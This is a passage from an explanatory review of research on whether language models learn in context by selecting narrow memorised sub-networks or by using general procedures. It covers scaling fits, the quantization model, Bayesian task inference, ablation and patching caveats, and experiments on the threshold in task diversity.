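They then looked at the loss, using about 200 data points that other researchers had reconstructed from the Chinchilla models of 2022. They fitted this equation:

L = a/width^α + b/depth^β + c/data^γ + L₀

The best-fit value of β was 1.2 ± 0.3. A value of 1 means that doubling the number of layers halves the part of the loss that depends on depth. The fitted equation differed from the actual losses by 0.4% on average.

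Averaging would give a value of 1 because the loss would fall as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers. If each layer contributes a share of 1/ℓ, with an independent error of similar size, the errors add up to about 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of this total error, which is about 1/ℓ.

A smooth path could give the same value under some conditions, so Liu and colleagues tested the two explanations by training toy networks, with 6 to 48 layers and no attention heads, to imitate a 128-layer network. When the larger network's layers were all identical, which makes its path smooth, β rose from about 1 to 3 during training. When its layers were unrelated, β stayed near 1, and the changes from layer to layer resembled those in Pythia. They concluded that language models probably reduce their loss by averaging over similar layers.

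They acknowledge that they proposed the equation rather than deriving it, and that they cannot rule out other mechanisms with the same effects. The fit also cannot show how much of the layers' error is independent. An error that all the layers share would not shrink with depth, so it would be counted in L₀, along with the part of text that no model could predict.

The scaling of loss with total model size is not much help either, because two different explanations fit the same exponent. If width and depth grow together and each reduces its part of the loss in inverse proportion, the loss falls as N^(−1/3), where N is now the number of parameters. This is close to the exponent measured for Chinchilla, 0.34. But Liu and Tegmark had already obtained one third from averaging across width alone, and said that the match might be a coincidence. Liu and colleagues instead attribute the effect of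 width to a limit on how well the model can represent its inputs.

A bigger problem for the ensemble account is that layers can average their errors and still compute something abstract. Liu and colleagues suggest that layers may form groups that each perform a different function, with averaging inside each group. Their example is the sentence "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the largest Pythia model should complete with "Seattle". They corrupted the building's name, then restored the model's internal activity in one place at a time. They found an earlier group of layers that retrieved information about the Space Needle and a later group that extracted the city. In the same way, ten layers could all contribute noisy versions of an abstract variable such as "answer in French", and a later group could use their average to translate any word.

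### Skills in order of frequency

A selecting ensemble needs specialists to select from. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model is a collection of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call *quanta*. A model has either learned a quantum or not. It learns the most useful ones first, and a larger model simply gets further down the list. They also assume that the frequency with which text calls on the k-th quantum follows a power law:

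frequency of quantum k ∝ 1/k^(α+1)

If each quantum reduces the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, the loss that remains after learning the first n is proportional to the combined frequency of all the rest:

remaining loss ∝ 1/n^α

The smooth improvement of language models would then conceal thousands of small jumps.

Michaud and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 500 subtasks. Each input contained a marker for the subtask and 100 random bits, and the network had to say whether three particular bits, different for each subtask, added up to an odd number. Some subtasks were much more common than others. The networks learned individual subtasks quite suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while their total loss fell smoothly along a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had constructed the data to suit it.

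For language, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. For each token they calculated the gradient, the direction in which training on that token would adjust the weights, and then grouped tokens with similar gradients. They expected predictions that depend on the same part of the network to require changes to the same weights. Many of the groups made sense, including one of cases where the model had to continue a numbered sequence. If the theory is right, the sizes of the groups should also follow a power law, with a slope of about −1.08 when plotted by rank on logarithmic scales. The measured slope was −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of 0.2 or more, so the agreement is loose.

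Real text also doesn't fit the simple picture of one quantum per token. Performance on most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of jumping at one, so each of those tokens would have to depend on several quanta. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

Even if the theory is correct, quanta need not be narrow. By definition, a quantum can retrieve one fact or implement an algorithm. The numbered-sequence group included many different numbers, so the skill behind it looks more like a general procedure than a memory. Michaud and colleagues also accept Gwern's point about memorising large sums. They treat quanta as independent for simplicity, but suggest that some may depend on others. General quanta that a model could combine would fit the abstraction account. The ensemble account requires quanta to be tied to particular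 tasks or formats, which these experiments do not establish.

### How examples could select a task

The quantization model does not explain how a prompt selects the right skills. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) offer an answer in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Training documents are coherent over long stretches. A document that begins as a recipe, for example, remains one, so a model can predict the end better if it infers the kind of document from the beginning. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property a concept. The examples in a few-shot prompt also share a concept, and the model can infer it in the same way.

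Treating each task as a concept, we can write the prediction as a weighted sum:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, new case) × p(task | examples)

The sum runs over all the tasks known from training. Bayes' rule gives the weight of each one:

p(task | examples) ∝ p(task) × p(examples | task)

The first factor on the right is the *prior*, the weight of the task before any examples. The second is the probability that the task would produce these examples. If a rare task has a prior of 0.01 and each example is ten times more likely under it than under the alternatives, each example multiplies the task's odds by ten.

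| Examples | Odds for the task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| 2 | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |

A task with a prior of only one in a million would still reach even odds after six such examples. But a task with a prior of zero keeps a weight of zero however many examples the user supplies, so the model can only use whichever known task fits best.

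Xie and colleagues tested the theory on GINC, a small artificial data set with the long-range coherence the theory requires. Transformers learned in context on it, and so did LSTMs, an older type of network that normally has no attention heads. Induction heads are therefore not essential for in-context learning on data of this kind. The experiments also reproduced some oddities of large language models. Larger networks learned better in context than smaller ones even when their training loss was the same, the order of the examples affected the results, and in some cases giving examples made the results worse.

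The effect of order is hard to reconcile with the simple formula above. If the examples are independent of each other given the task, their probabilities multiply, and the product is the same in any order. A model whose answer depends on the order applies the formula only approximately, if at all.

A more general test of the same kind feeds a model its own output. Suppose a model reads a series of coin flips and gives the next one a 70% chance of being heads. It then generates that flip itself and predicts the following one. Its new prediction may be higher or lower, but a Bayesian learner's predictions must average 70% across the possible generated flips, because a flip the model made up is not new evidence. Statisticians call this the martingale property. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply expert knowledge for statistical models, cites evidence from that year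 that large language models violate it, but also cites other work that finds in-context learning consistent with Bayesian inference.

Whether a model follows Bayes' rule would not decide between abstractions and narrow sub-networks. A model could use a cruder rule to give more weight to the sub-networks that fit the examples, and it would still be selecting among sub-networks. A model could also follow Bayes' rule perfectly without containing any narrow sub-networks. For example, one model might have separate French and Spanish translators and divide the weight between them. Another might have a single translator, controlled by a variable for the target language, and spread probability over the variable's possible values. Both could assign exactly the same probabilities to "chien" and "perro" for every prompt. Bayes' rule describes what the model does with its input, and the tasks it sums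 over need not correspond to separate parts of the network.

The tasks on the list need not all have appeared in training. If a model treats "translate" and "double the last letter" as separate elements of a concept, their combination can have a prior above zero even though no training document contained it. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes work in which transformers imitated a Bayesian predictor and also generalised to classes of function that were absent from training, a result that a fixed collection of stored tasks would not explain.

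### Several tasks at once

If a model gives weight to several tasks, it should sometimes perform more than one at once. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) reports that various language models can do this, and calls it *task superposition*. When the examples in a prompt come from different tasks, the model assigns probability to each task's answer. Larger models predicted the distribution of tasks more accurately.

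This result supports the idea of weighted tasks but does not fit the simple version of the formula. For example, a prompt might contain three French translations and one Spanish one, followed by "dog". As before, a French specialist gives each French answer a probability of 0.5 and each Spanish answer 0.01, and a Spanish specialist does the reverse. The simple formula treats all four examples as coming from one task, so the odds for French are 2,500 to 1, and "perro" should get almost no probability. A model that matched the mixture would give "chien" about three times the probability of "perro". To do that, it would have to treat the mixture as a separate possible task or weight the tasks by some other rule.

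*Everything Everywhere All at Once* also reports that, during superposition, models appear to mix the *task vectors* of the individual tasks. These are internal encodings of a task, much like the function vectors that Yin and Steinhardt studied. A mixed vector shows that both tasks are active, but not how the model carries them out. Separate French and Spanish sub-networks might each respond to their own part of the vector, or a single translation network might use the whole vector as its language setting and spread its answer across both languages.

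## What each account predicts and what the tests can show

The two accounts disagree about how general a network's working parts are. It is easy to confuse this with how many parts contribute to an answer, but a network could combine the two in any way. Here are four ways it might add 36 and 59:

| | One part gives the answer | Many parts contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | It looks up a stored answer to 36 + 59 | It combines hundreds of rules of thumb, each for a small range of numbers |
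| General | It runs a procedure that works for any sum | It averages a hundred noisy copies of that procedure |

A part here means a whole sub-network, so a procedure with three stages, each useless without the others, counts as one part.

Few-shot learning belongs in the top row on the ensemble account and in the bottom row on the abstraction account, but both accounts are compatible with either column. nostalgebraist's averaged memories would go in the top right. An ensemble that uses only its French specialist for the translation prompt would go in the top left for that prompt, even though it uses other specialists elsewhere. Gwern's 2020 theory belongs in the bottom right, because his general sub-networks still form an ensemble. Evidence that many parts contribute to an answer therefore doesn't show which account is right.

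A model can also belong in different cells for different tasks. As an example for the top-right cell, *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites a transformer that other researchers had trained on moves in the board game Othello. The transformer tracked the board using many local rules, including one that applied only when a piece had just been placed on A4 and both B4 and C4 were occupied.

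### Predictions for six tests

| Test | If the parts are general | If the parts are narrow | Expected either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on more distinct tasks | Accuracy on new tasks jumps once the model learns a general method | Accuracy on new tasks creeps up as the stored tasks get closer to them | Accuracy on new tasks improves |
| Use a rule absent from training | The model can follow it if it knows the components | The model falls back on the nearest known task | The model fails if it lacks a component |
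| Change a task's format | The same components do the work | Different components do the work | The model does well in common formats |
| Remove components | Damage spreads to every task that uses them | Damage stays within a few tasks or formats | Damage is gradual if many parts contribute |
| Follow the order of learning | General solutions replace narrow ones | Narrow solutions keep accumulating | Narrow solutions come first |
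| Use a larger model | More tasks share components | The model has more specialists, or more estimates to average | Accuracy rises |

The prediction about task diversity depends on how quickly stored tasks cover the range of possible tasks. Suppose each task is defined by d adjustable settings, and a narrow model handles a new task with the nearest of the T tasks it has stored. The typical distance to the nearest stored task falls as 1/T^(1/d). With eight settings, halving that distance takes 2⁸, or 256, times as many tasks. A model that blends several nearby tasks could do better, but it should still improve more slowly than one that has found the general rule.

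Success on an unfamiliar rule is more informative than failure. If the task is to translate a word into French and double its last letter, a model that answers "chienn" for "dog" has probably combined two procedures, unless such lists appeared in its training text. A model that answers "chien" may have no separate procedures, or it may have both but be unable to combine them in a single step.

Changing the format is most useful when researchers compare errors as well as accuracy. A model might mistranslate 10% of words in lists with arrows and 10% in full sentences. If it used two separate translators with unrelated errors, both would fail on only about 1% of words, while a shared translator would fail on roughly the same 10% in both formats. Even separate translators would tend to fail on the same rare words, so the comparison should use words that are about equally common.

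The order of learning is harder to interpret because both accounts expect narrow solutions first. Douglas also suggests that a network can learn structured sub-models at the same time as ones that memorise. If so, accuracy might rise suddenly when a general solution begins to dominate, long after it first appeared.

### What removing components can show

Consider two imaginary networks with 100 components each. In one, every component makes an independent estimate of the answer and the network averages them with equal weight. In the other, three of the components form a chain, each stage of which is necessary, and the other 97 do nothing for this task. A researcher deletes components at random:

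| Components deleted | Error variance of the average, relative to the start | Chance that the three-stage chain survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 73% |
| 50 | 2 | 12% |
| 90 | 10 | 0.07% |

The variance of an average of independent estimates is inversely proportional to their number, so deleting half of them only doubles the variance and raises the typical error, its square root, by 41%. If the estimates' errors have a correlation of 0.5, deleting half raises the variance by just 1%. But deleting any one stage of the chain destroys the answer.

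This calculation assumes that the network averages only the remaining estimates. If the researcher replaces 50 estimates with zeros and the network still divides by 100, an answer of 95 becomes about 47. A language model may be affected less, because it selects tokens by comparing their scores, and halving every score doesn't change which token scores highest.

A gradual decline suggests that many components contribute, but it doesn't show that they are narrow. A hundred noisy copies of a correct addition procedure would produce the same figures as a hundred unrelated rules of thumb. A sudden collapse doesn't show that the solution is general, either. Retrieving a memorised fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, can take several steps that depend on one another, so it could also fail suddenly.

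A single variable can also have gradual effects if the network spreads it over many neurons, the individual units within a layer. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on questions that required two steps. One question was a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar, with Simba as the intermediate step. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activity on the riddle with their activity on a simpler question whose answer is Simba. The models then tended to answer "Simba" to the riddle.

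Twelve neurons have only 4,096 possible subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. The effect on the riddle grew smoothly as more neurons were included, and the smallest subset that reversed the model's preference had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. The full group reversed the preference in 28 cases across the three models, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse it alone. This redundancy fits either a collection of separate sub-networks or one internal variable that several neurons carry together.

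To learn how general a component is, researchers need to remove it and see which tasks suffer. If removing it harms French translation in lists, sentences and dialogues, it is probably not specific to lists. But another of Yavuz's experiments shows that even this test can mislead. A model with 600 million parameters answered questions about capitals by choosing between two cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the score gap between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. The damage carried over to reworded questions and new countries, as one would expect of a general component for recalling capitals.

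Yavuz then replaced the same neurons' activity with their activity from other capital questions, and the gap hardly changed. Their activity had been nearly the same for every question. Zeroing it had put the model in an abnormal state by removing a constant signal it relied on, but Yavuz found no evidence that this signal contained information about which city was correct.

Backup heads can cause the opposite error by making a necessary stage of a general procedure look like a dispensable member of an ensemble. Researchers can reduce this problem by deleting groups of components together, but they need to know which components can substitute for each other.

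### What patching can show

Patching can show that a component's activity is sufficient for a result without showing that it normally causes that result. In Yavuz's riddles, the copied activity might have supplied the name "Simba", or it might have disrupted the step that leads to Scar. Yavuz checked this by copying activity from an unrelated two-step question. This typically removed 85% to 92% of the original score gap between the right answer and the intermediate one, depending on the model, although results varied widely between questions. Much of the effect therefore didn't depend on copying the matching name, and Yavuz does not claim that the neurons represent only the intermediate answer.

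Patching can also miss most of a mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a circuit for recognising the phrase "Nobel Peace". An attention head brings information about "Nobel" forward, and a neuron in the next layer combines it with "Peace". Copying that neuron's activity into a run on a different phrase is enough to restore the behaviour, so this test finds only the neuron. Corrupting each component in the original run also reveals the head and both words. A researcher who used only the first test might conclude that the neuron alone recognises the phrase.

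Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that changing a model's output by editing a component doesn't establish that the component is the only mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that several different circuits could perfectly reproduce a small network's behaviour and that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations, so there may be no single explanation to find in such networks.

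A successful patch between formats would still be useful evidence. If activity from a list with arrows makes the model translate into French in the middle of a sentence, later components can use the same signal in both settings. But the experiment would not show whether the model normally produces that signal when processing a sentence.

### Correct answers and internal organisation

A network's behaviour alone cannot show how it works inside. Kumar and colleagues illustrated this with two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Users of Picbreeder, a website for breeding images, evolved one network by repeatedly choosing pictures they found interesting. Kumar and colleagues trained the other by gradient descent to copy that network's picture, starting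 from random weights in an equivalent architecture.

The pictures look identical, but the evolved network represents the skull's left-right symmetry in its early layers and reuses it throughout, while the trained network's internal patterns are disorderly and become symmetric only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth and leave the rest intact. Such changes in the trained network distort the skull in meaningless ways.

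Kumar and colleagues propose that ordinary training tends to produce a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured if the network handles one concept through several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if functions that should be independent interfere with each other. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. The disconnected mechanisms correspond closely to the narrow parts in the ensemble account. The hypothesis is broader than few-shot learning, and Kumar and colleagues present it as a possibility for language models.

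Gwern's argument depends on varied training, so the skull is a poor test of it because the trained network saw only one picture. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might unify the two halves, but say it might also produce better results with more fracture. Unlike with the skull networks, nobody can check every input to a language model, so a hidden difference between two language models could still show up on a prompt that nobody has tried.

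Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but gave 10 instead of 9 for chickens, ducks and geese in all three. They call this "clear evidence" that it used different algorithms for different objects. But GPT-3 might have used the same addition procedure for both problems and misread one of the quantities in the second. GPT-4 answers both problems correctly, and they acknowledge that this could reflect either a unified procedure or better coverage by separate ones. Later they say that GPT-4's procedure seems to have become unified, which its answers aren't enough to justify.

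Later work qualifies the hypothesis but does not overturn it. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept an evolved network's sparse wiring, reset its adjustable weights and trained it by gradient descent. The trained network had partly reusable, often symmetric internal features. They obtained similar features by repeatedly removing near-duplicate neurons from a trained network and retraining it, which reduced it from 5,477 weights to 343. So gradient descent can find better-organised solutions, though in these experiments it did so only with particular wiring and depths. They tested only small image networks, not transformers.

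In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) instead changed the training objective. They trained a second network to compress the first one's internal activity, and rewarded the first network for being easy to compress. The first network's internal patterns became more regular while its picture stayed nearly the same. The same method helped a transformer learn division modulo 97, in which whole numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. The transformer needed fewer than a tenth as many training steps to generalise.

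Further training can also reveal internal differences. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared networks that all computed y = |x|. They built some by hand to store the slope once for both sides of the graph and trained others from scratch. They then repeatedly retrained each network to a different slope and back, using only positive values of x. When the changes in slope were small, the hand-built networks stayed much more accurate for negative values. A similar test of a language model would change how it performs a task in one format and check whether its behaviour in another format changes too. Both this team and Sheppard and colleagues' team include people who proposed the original hypothesis, so independent replications would be valuable.

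### Proving that a task is new

Tests on unfamiliar rules also have a problem, because it is very hard to prove that a task was absent from web-scale training data. If a certain kind of word puzzle made up one billionth of GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens, there would still be 300 tokens of it, enough for about 20 short examples. A researcher who read a million randomly chosen tokens would have at most a one in a thousand chance of finding any of them. Searching for exact phrases could miss the task too, since it may appear in another language, with different symbols or as part of a longer exercise. And many developers don't release their training data.

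Researchers can choose a rule at random so that it is almost certainly new to the model. For example, there are about 4 × 10²⁶ ciphers that replace each letter of the alphabet with a letter, using every letter once, so hardly any of them can have appeared in training. But ciphers in general are common. A model that works out a random one from examples must have computed the mapping from the prompt, but it may have a specialist procedure for ciphers and no ability to infer other kinds of rule. Training a small model on artificial data avoids this uncertainty, because the researcher knows every task it has seen, but the model may learn differently from one trained on ordinary text.

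## Does varied training replace memorised tasks with a general method?

When researchers train small transformers on made-up tasks, they know which tasks the model has seen. They can also choose how many tasks to include and, if the tasks are simple enough, calculate what a perfect memoriser and a perfect general method would each answer. They can then check which the network's answers match more closely.

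### Linear regression with a fixed list of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, did this with linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight coefficients, w, and each example consists of eight random inputs, x, and an answer:

y = w·x + noise

Here w·x is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its coefficient. The network read 16 examples of one task in a row and predicted each answer from the examples before it. The researchers drew M tasks at random before training, and every training sequence used one of them. The inputs and the noise were new each time, so the network could memorise tasks but gained nothing by memorising particular examples.

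The best method for those M tasks is a *memorising estimator*, which guesses the coefficients by taking a weighted average over the list:

w = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_M w_M, where pᵢ ∝ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²)

Eᵢ is the total squared error that task i would make on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. This is Bayesian task selection of the kind Xie and colleagues proposed, with an equal prior for every task on the list. The general alternative is *ridge regression*, a standard statistical method that needs no list and calculates the coefficients from the examples:

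w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X is a table with one row of inputs for each example, y is the list of answers, and I is the identity matrix. Without the σ²I term, the formula would give the ordinary line of best fit. The extra term pulls the estimate towards zero when there are few examples, which helps on average because the researchers drew the coefficients from a bell curve centred on zero.

The difference is easiest to see with a single slope. Suppose the training tasks had slopes of −1 and +1, and the prompt comes from a new task with a slope of 0.5. Let every example have x = 1 and y = 0.5, with σ² = 0.25 as in the experiments. After one example, the squared error is 0.25 for the slope +1 and 2.25 for the slope −1. Dividing the difference by 2σ² gives 4, so the odds in favour of +1 are e⁴, or about 55 to 1. Ridge regression estimates the slope as Σxy/(Σx² + σ²), which is 0.5/1.25, or 0.4.

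| Examples | Memorising estimator | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.964 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.444 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.471 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.492 |

The memorising estimator settles on +1, and further examples can't correct it because the true slope, 0.5, isn't on its list. But it is more accurate on the tasks it has memorised. If the true slope were +1, its estimate after one example would be 0.999, compared with 0.8 for ridge regression, so training on those two slopes rewards memorising.

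As the list grows, the two estimators converge. Ridge regression gives the same result as a weighted average over every possible slope, with the bell curve as the prior. If the list held a thousand slopes drawn from that curve, several would be close to 0.5 on either side, and their weighted average would be almost identical to the ridge estimate. With eight coefficients, the list needs far more tasks to cover the possibilities. Success on new tasks is therefore evidence of a general method only when the list is too short for the memorising estimator to succeed on them too.

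### Where the network stopped memorising

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network matched the memorising estimator and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. This happened much sooner than memorising more tasks could explain, since going from 64 to 16,384 tasks only halves the typical distance from a new task to the nearest memorised one. At 32,768 tasks, the network predicted new tasks about as well as ridge regression, while the memorising estimator was still much worse.

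Raventós and colleagues place the threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks because the effect of training on more sequences from each task reverses there. Below the threshold, this extra training moved the network's predictions away from ridge regression. Above it, the extra training moved them closer, even though memorising the tasks would have given a lower training loss. A smaller network with half as many layers had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

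For this kind of problem, nostalgebraist's picture of averaged memories seems to be wrong once training is varied enough. A network that stored each task imprecisely might still handle new tasks that fall between the stored ones. The researchers tested this by blurring the memorising estimator, using the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, and the network still beat it. They also tested tasks halfway between pairs of training tasks. On these, a network trained on 32 tasks did no better than the memorising estimator, one trained on 1,024 did better but fell short of ridge regression, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression.

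Doubling the number of coefficients from 8 to 16, and again to 32, only about doubled the threshold each time, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. A network that relied on stored tasks would have needed far more of them.

It is less clear why the network stopped memorising. A table of 32,768 tasks with eight coefficients each has 262,144 entries, and a network of this shape has roughly 1.6 million weights, so it might have had room for the table. Widening the main network also left its threshold unchanged. But widening or deepening the smaller network raised its threshold, which suggests that its size had limited how much it could memorise. *Weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, lowered the main network's threshold, though it also made the predictions worse. The last two findings fit Gwern's argument that limits on a network's size or weights favour general rules.

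### From recognising tasks to learning them

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, had already seen a similar change with images. They started from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and made each task by choosing one random way to mix the pixels of every image and shuffling the ten labels. In one task, every 3 might become a certain kind of grey noise with the label 7. The transformer read a series of these labelled images and then had to label another.

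With few training tasks, the network was accurate from the first image of a task it had trained on, and seeing examples did not improve its accuracy. With more training tasks, it improved as it read the examples, but only on tasks it had trained on (task recognition). With at least 8,192 training tasks, it also improved on new ones (task learning). An ordinary classifier that saw one image at a time could fit more training tasks as its size increased, but it never performed well on new ones.

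The procedure also worked on other kinds of image. The table gives accuracy after 99 labelled examples for a transformer trained only on scrambled digits. For comparison, it includes a network that learned each task by ordinary gradient descent, updating its weights after every example. Guessing would score 10%.

| Images | Transformer, reading examples | Gradient descent on the same number of examples |
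|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 62.2% | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 53.4% | 37.9% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR10) | 19.4% | 14.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 14.6% | 10.2% |

The transformer classified images of clothing as well as one trained on scrambled images of clothing. The first transformer can't have memorised those tasks, so this is good evidence that it learned a general method. The method is still limited to one kind of problem, assigning an image to one of ten classes by comparing it with labelled images.

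Variety alone wasn't enough to produce a general method. When Kirsch and colleagues used too many tasks for the amount of training, the network learned neither the tasks nor the general method within 50,000 steps. Larger batches helped, as did using the same label order in a fixed fraction of the training data. Kirsch and colleagues suggest that ordinary language may contain similar easy patterns that help a network start learning.

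### New kinds of task

A new set of coefficients or a new scramble is still a familiar kind of task. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) tested how far transformers could generalise beyond the kinds of task they were trained on in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*. They trained transformers on mixtures of two families of functions and drew a new function for every sequence, so the network could not rely on memorised functions.

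One mixture contained linear functions with 20 coefficients. In half of the training sequences all 20 were nonzero, and in the other half only two were. The two families need different methods, because 16 examples are too few to determine 20 coefficients but can be enough to find two. The network did about as well on each family as networks trained on that family alone, so it could identify the family from the examples. When about four coefficients were nonzero, its predictions fell between those of the two single-family networks.

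To test whether that in-between behaviour meant the network could combine what it knew, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a network on straight lines and cosine waves. It predicted either kind well, but its predictions became erratic when the examples came from a weighted sum of a line and a wave, unless one of the two dominated. It also failed on waves with frequencies far outside the usual range. The training frequencies averaged 1, and only about 100 of the billion training functions would have had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5.

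Adding a line to a wave is a mathematical counterpart of translating a word and then doubling its last letter. The ensemble account predicts this failure for a network that can select a specialist but cannot combine two. Each specialist was still fairly general, since it worked for functions it had not been trained on.

The test was also hard for the abstraction account, because the training mixture had only two families of functions and never required the network to add a function from one to a function from the other. Raventós's networks memorised too when they were trained on only a few tasks. A network trained on hundreds of families, including some sums, might learn to add functions in general, but Yadlowsky and colleagues did not try this. Their result still shows that endless variety within a family need not produce a method that works outside it.

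### A mixture of memorising and general predictions

A network might also do some of each. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, modelled its predictions as a weighted average of a memorising predictor, M, and a general one, G:

prediction = s(η) × M + (1 − s(η)) × G

The function s(η) = 1/(1 + e^(−η)) turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1. At η = 0, the two predictors count equally. In the earlier case with a true slope of +1, the predictors give estimates of 0.999 and 0.8 after one example, so an equal mixture would use a slope of about 0.9.

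The researchers tested this on linear regression, on a classification problem, and on predicting the next ball drawn from an urn. For the urn, the memorising predictor infers which training urn the balls are coming from, while the general one estimates the proportions from the balls drawn so far. The weight depends on a trade-off between loss and complexity:

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

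N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors. The constants γ, α and β are fitted to the networks' behaviour; γ sets the scale, α controls how quickly extra training loses its effect, and β controls how much complexity counts. To estimate complexity, the researchers ran ordinary file-compression programs on the code and data that each predictor needs, and used the smallest compressed size. The memorising predictor needs its list of tasks, so its complexity grows as tasks are added.

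This resembles the description-length criterion but does not explain why networks would favour simple predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that they do, citing other evidence, and show that the equation fits poorly without such assumptions.

With them, it fits very well. Across 72 sets of conditions, in which the researchers varied the network's width, the length of the prompt and the dimension of the task, the mixture closely matched the networks' predictions:

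| Problem | Measure of fit | Mean result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | R² (1 is a perfect fit) | 0.97 |
| Classification | Agreement | 0.92 |
| Balls from an urn | Rank correlation | 0.97 |

The equation also predicts that a general method may not last. The complexity term stays the same throughout training, while the loss term keeps growing, so a network can start with the simpler general method and later switch to memorising. Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch:

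N* = [log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, the exponent would be 2. If adding tasks then doubled the complexity term and halved the benefit of memorising, the switch would take 16 times as long. In the urn experiments, the delay did grow faster than the number of tasks. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) also deals with in-context learning that appears and then vanishes.

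This is the reverse of the order in Gwern's argument, where memorising comes first and a general rule overtakes it. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Once a model has a working addition procedure, it gains nothing from memorising sums. In these experiments, memorising the list of tasks does help, because every training sequence comes from a task on the list and no general method has that information. The general method is an easier approximation, which the model can improve on by memorising the tasks.

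Wurgaft and colleagues also disagree with Raventós and colleagues about very varied training. In the urn experiments, they found that even networks trained on many tasks drifted slowly towards memorising. Raventós and colleagues saw no such drift above their threshold, even after training a small network for two million steps. The two findings may be compatible, because the experiments used different problems and a drift might have begun with still longer training. According to the equation, the general method could also last indefinitely if there were so many tasks that memorising them hardly improved the predictions.

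The good fit is limited evidence about sub-networks. It covers only sequences from training tasks, so it doesn't show how a partly memorising network handles a new task. It also describes only outputs, so it cannot show whether the two predictors exist as separate sub-networks.

### Separate circuits for memorising and generalising

More direct evidence comes from networks trained on Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for each symbol depend only on the symbol before it, so a table of those probabilities describes the chain completely. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on a fixed set of chains and found four strategies, depending on the number of chains and the length of training:

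| | Uses how often each symbol appears | Uses which symbols follow which |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising | Identifies the chain from symbol frequencies, then uses its stored table | Identifies the chain from pairs of symbols, then uses its stored table |
| General | Predicts symbols in proportion to their frequency so far | Predicts whatever has tended to follow the current symbol so far |

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) reproduced the four strategies in two-layer transformers with chains of ten symbols. They then traced the circuit behind each strategy by ablating the connections between components one at a time.

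The better general strategy uses an induction head, which here averages over all the earlier matches instead of copying from one. The better memorising strategy uses a different circuit, in which the first layer encodes each neighbouring pair of symbols and attention in the second layer averages these codes into a single task vector. The rest of the second layer combines that vector with the current symbol to produce the stored probabilities. When the researchers patched the task vector from one chain's sequence into a run on another chain's sequence, the network predicted with the first chain's stored probabilities.

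This is an unusually clear case of task recognition inside a network. It also shows that a single small transformer can learn either a general circuit or a memorising one for the same problem, depending on two thresholds.

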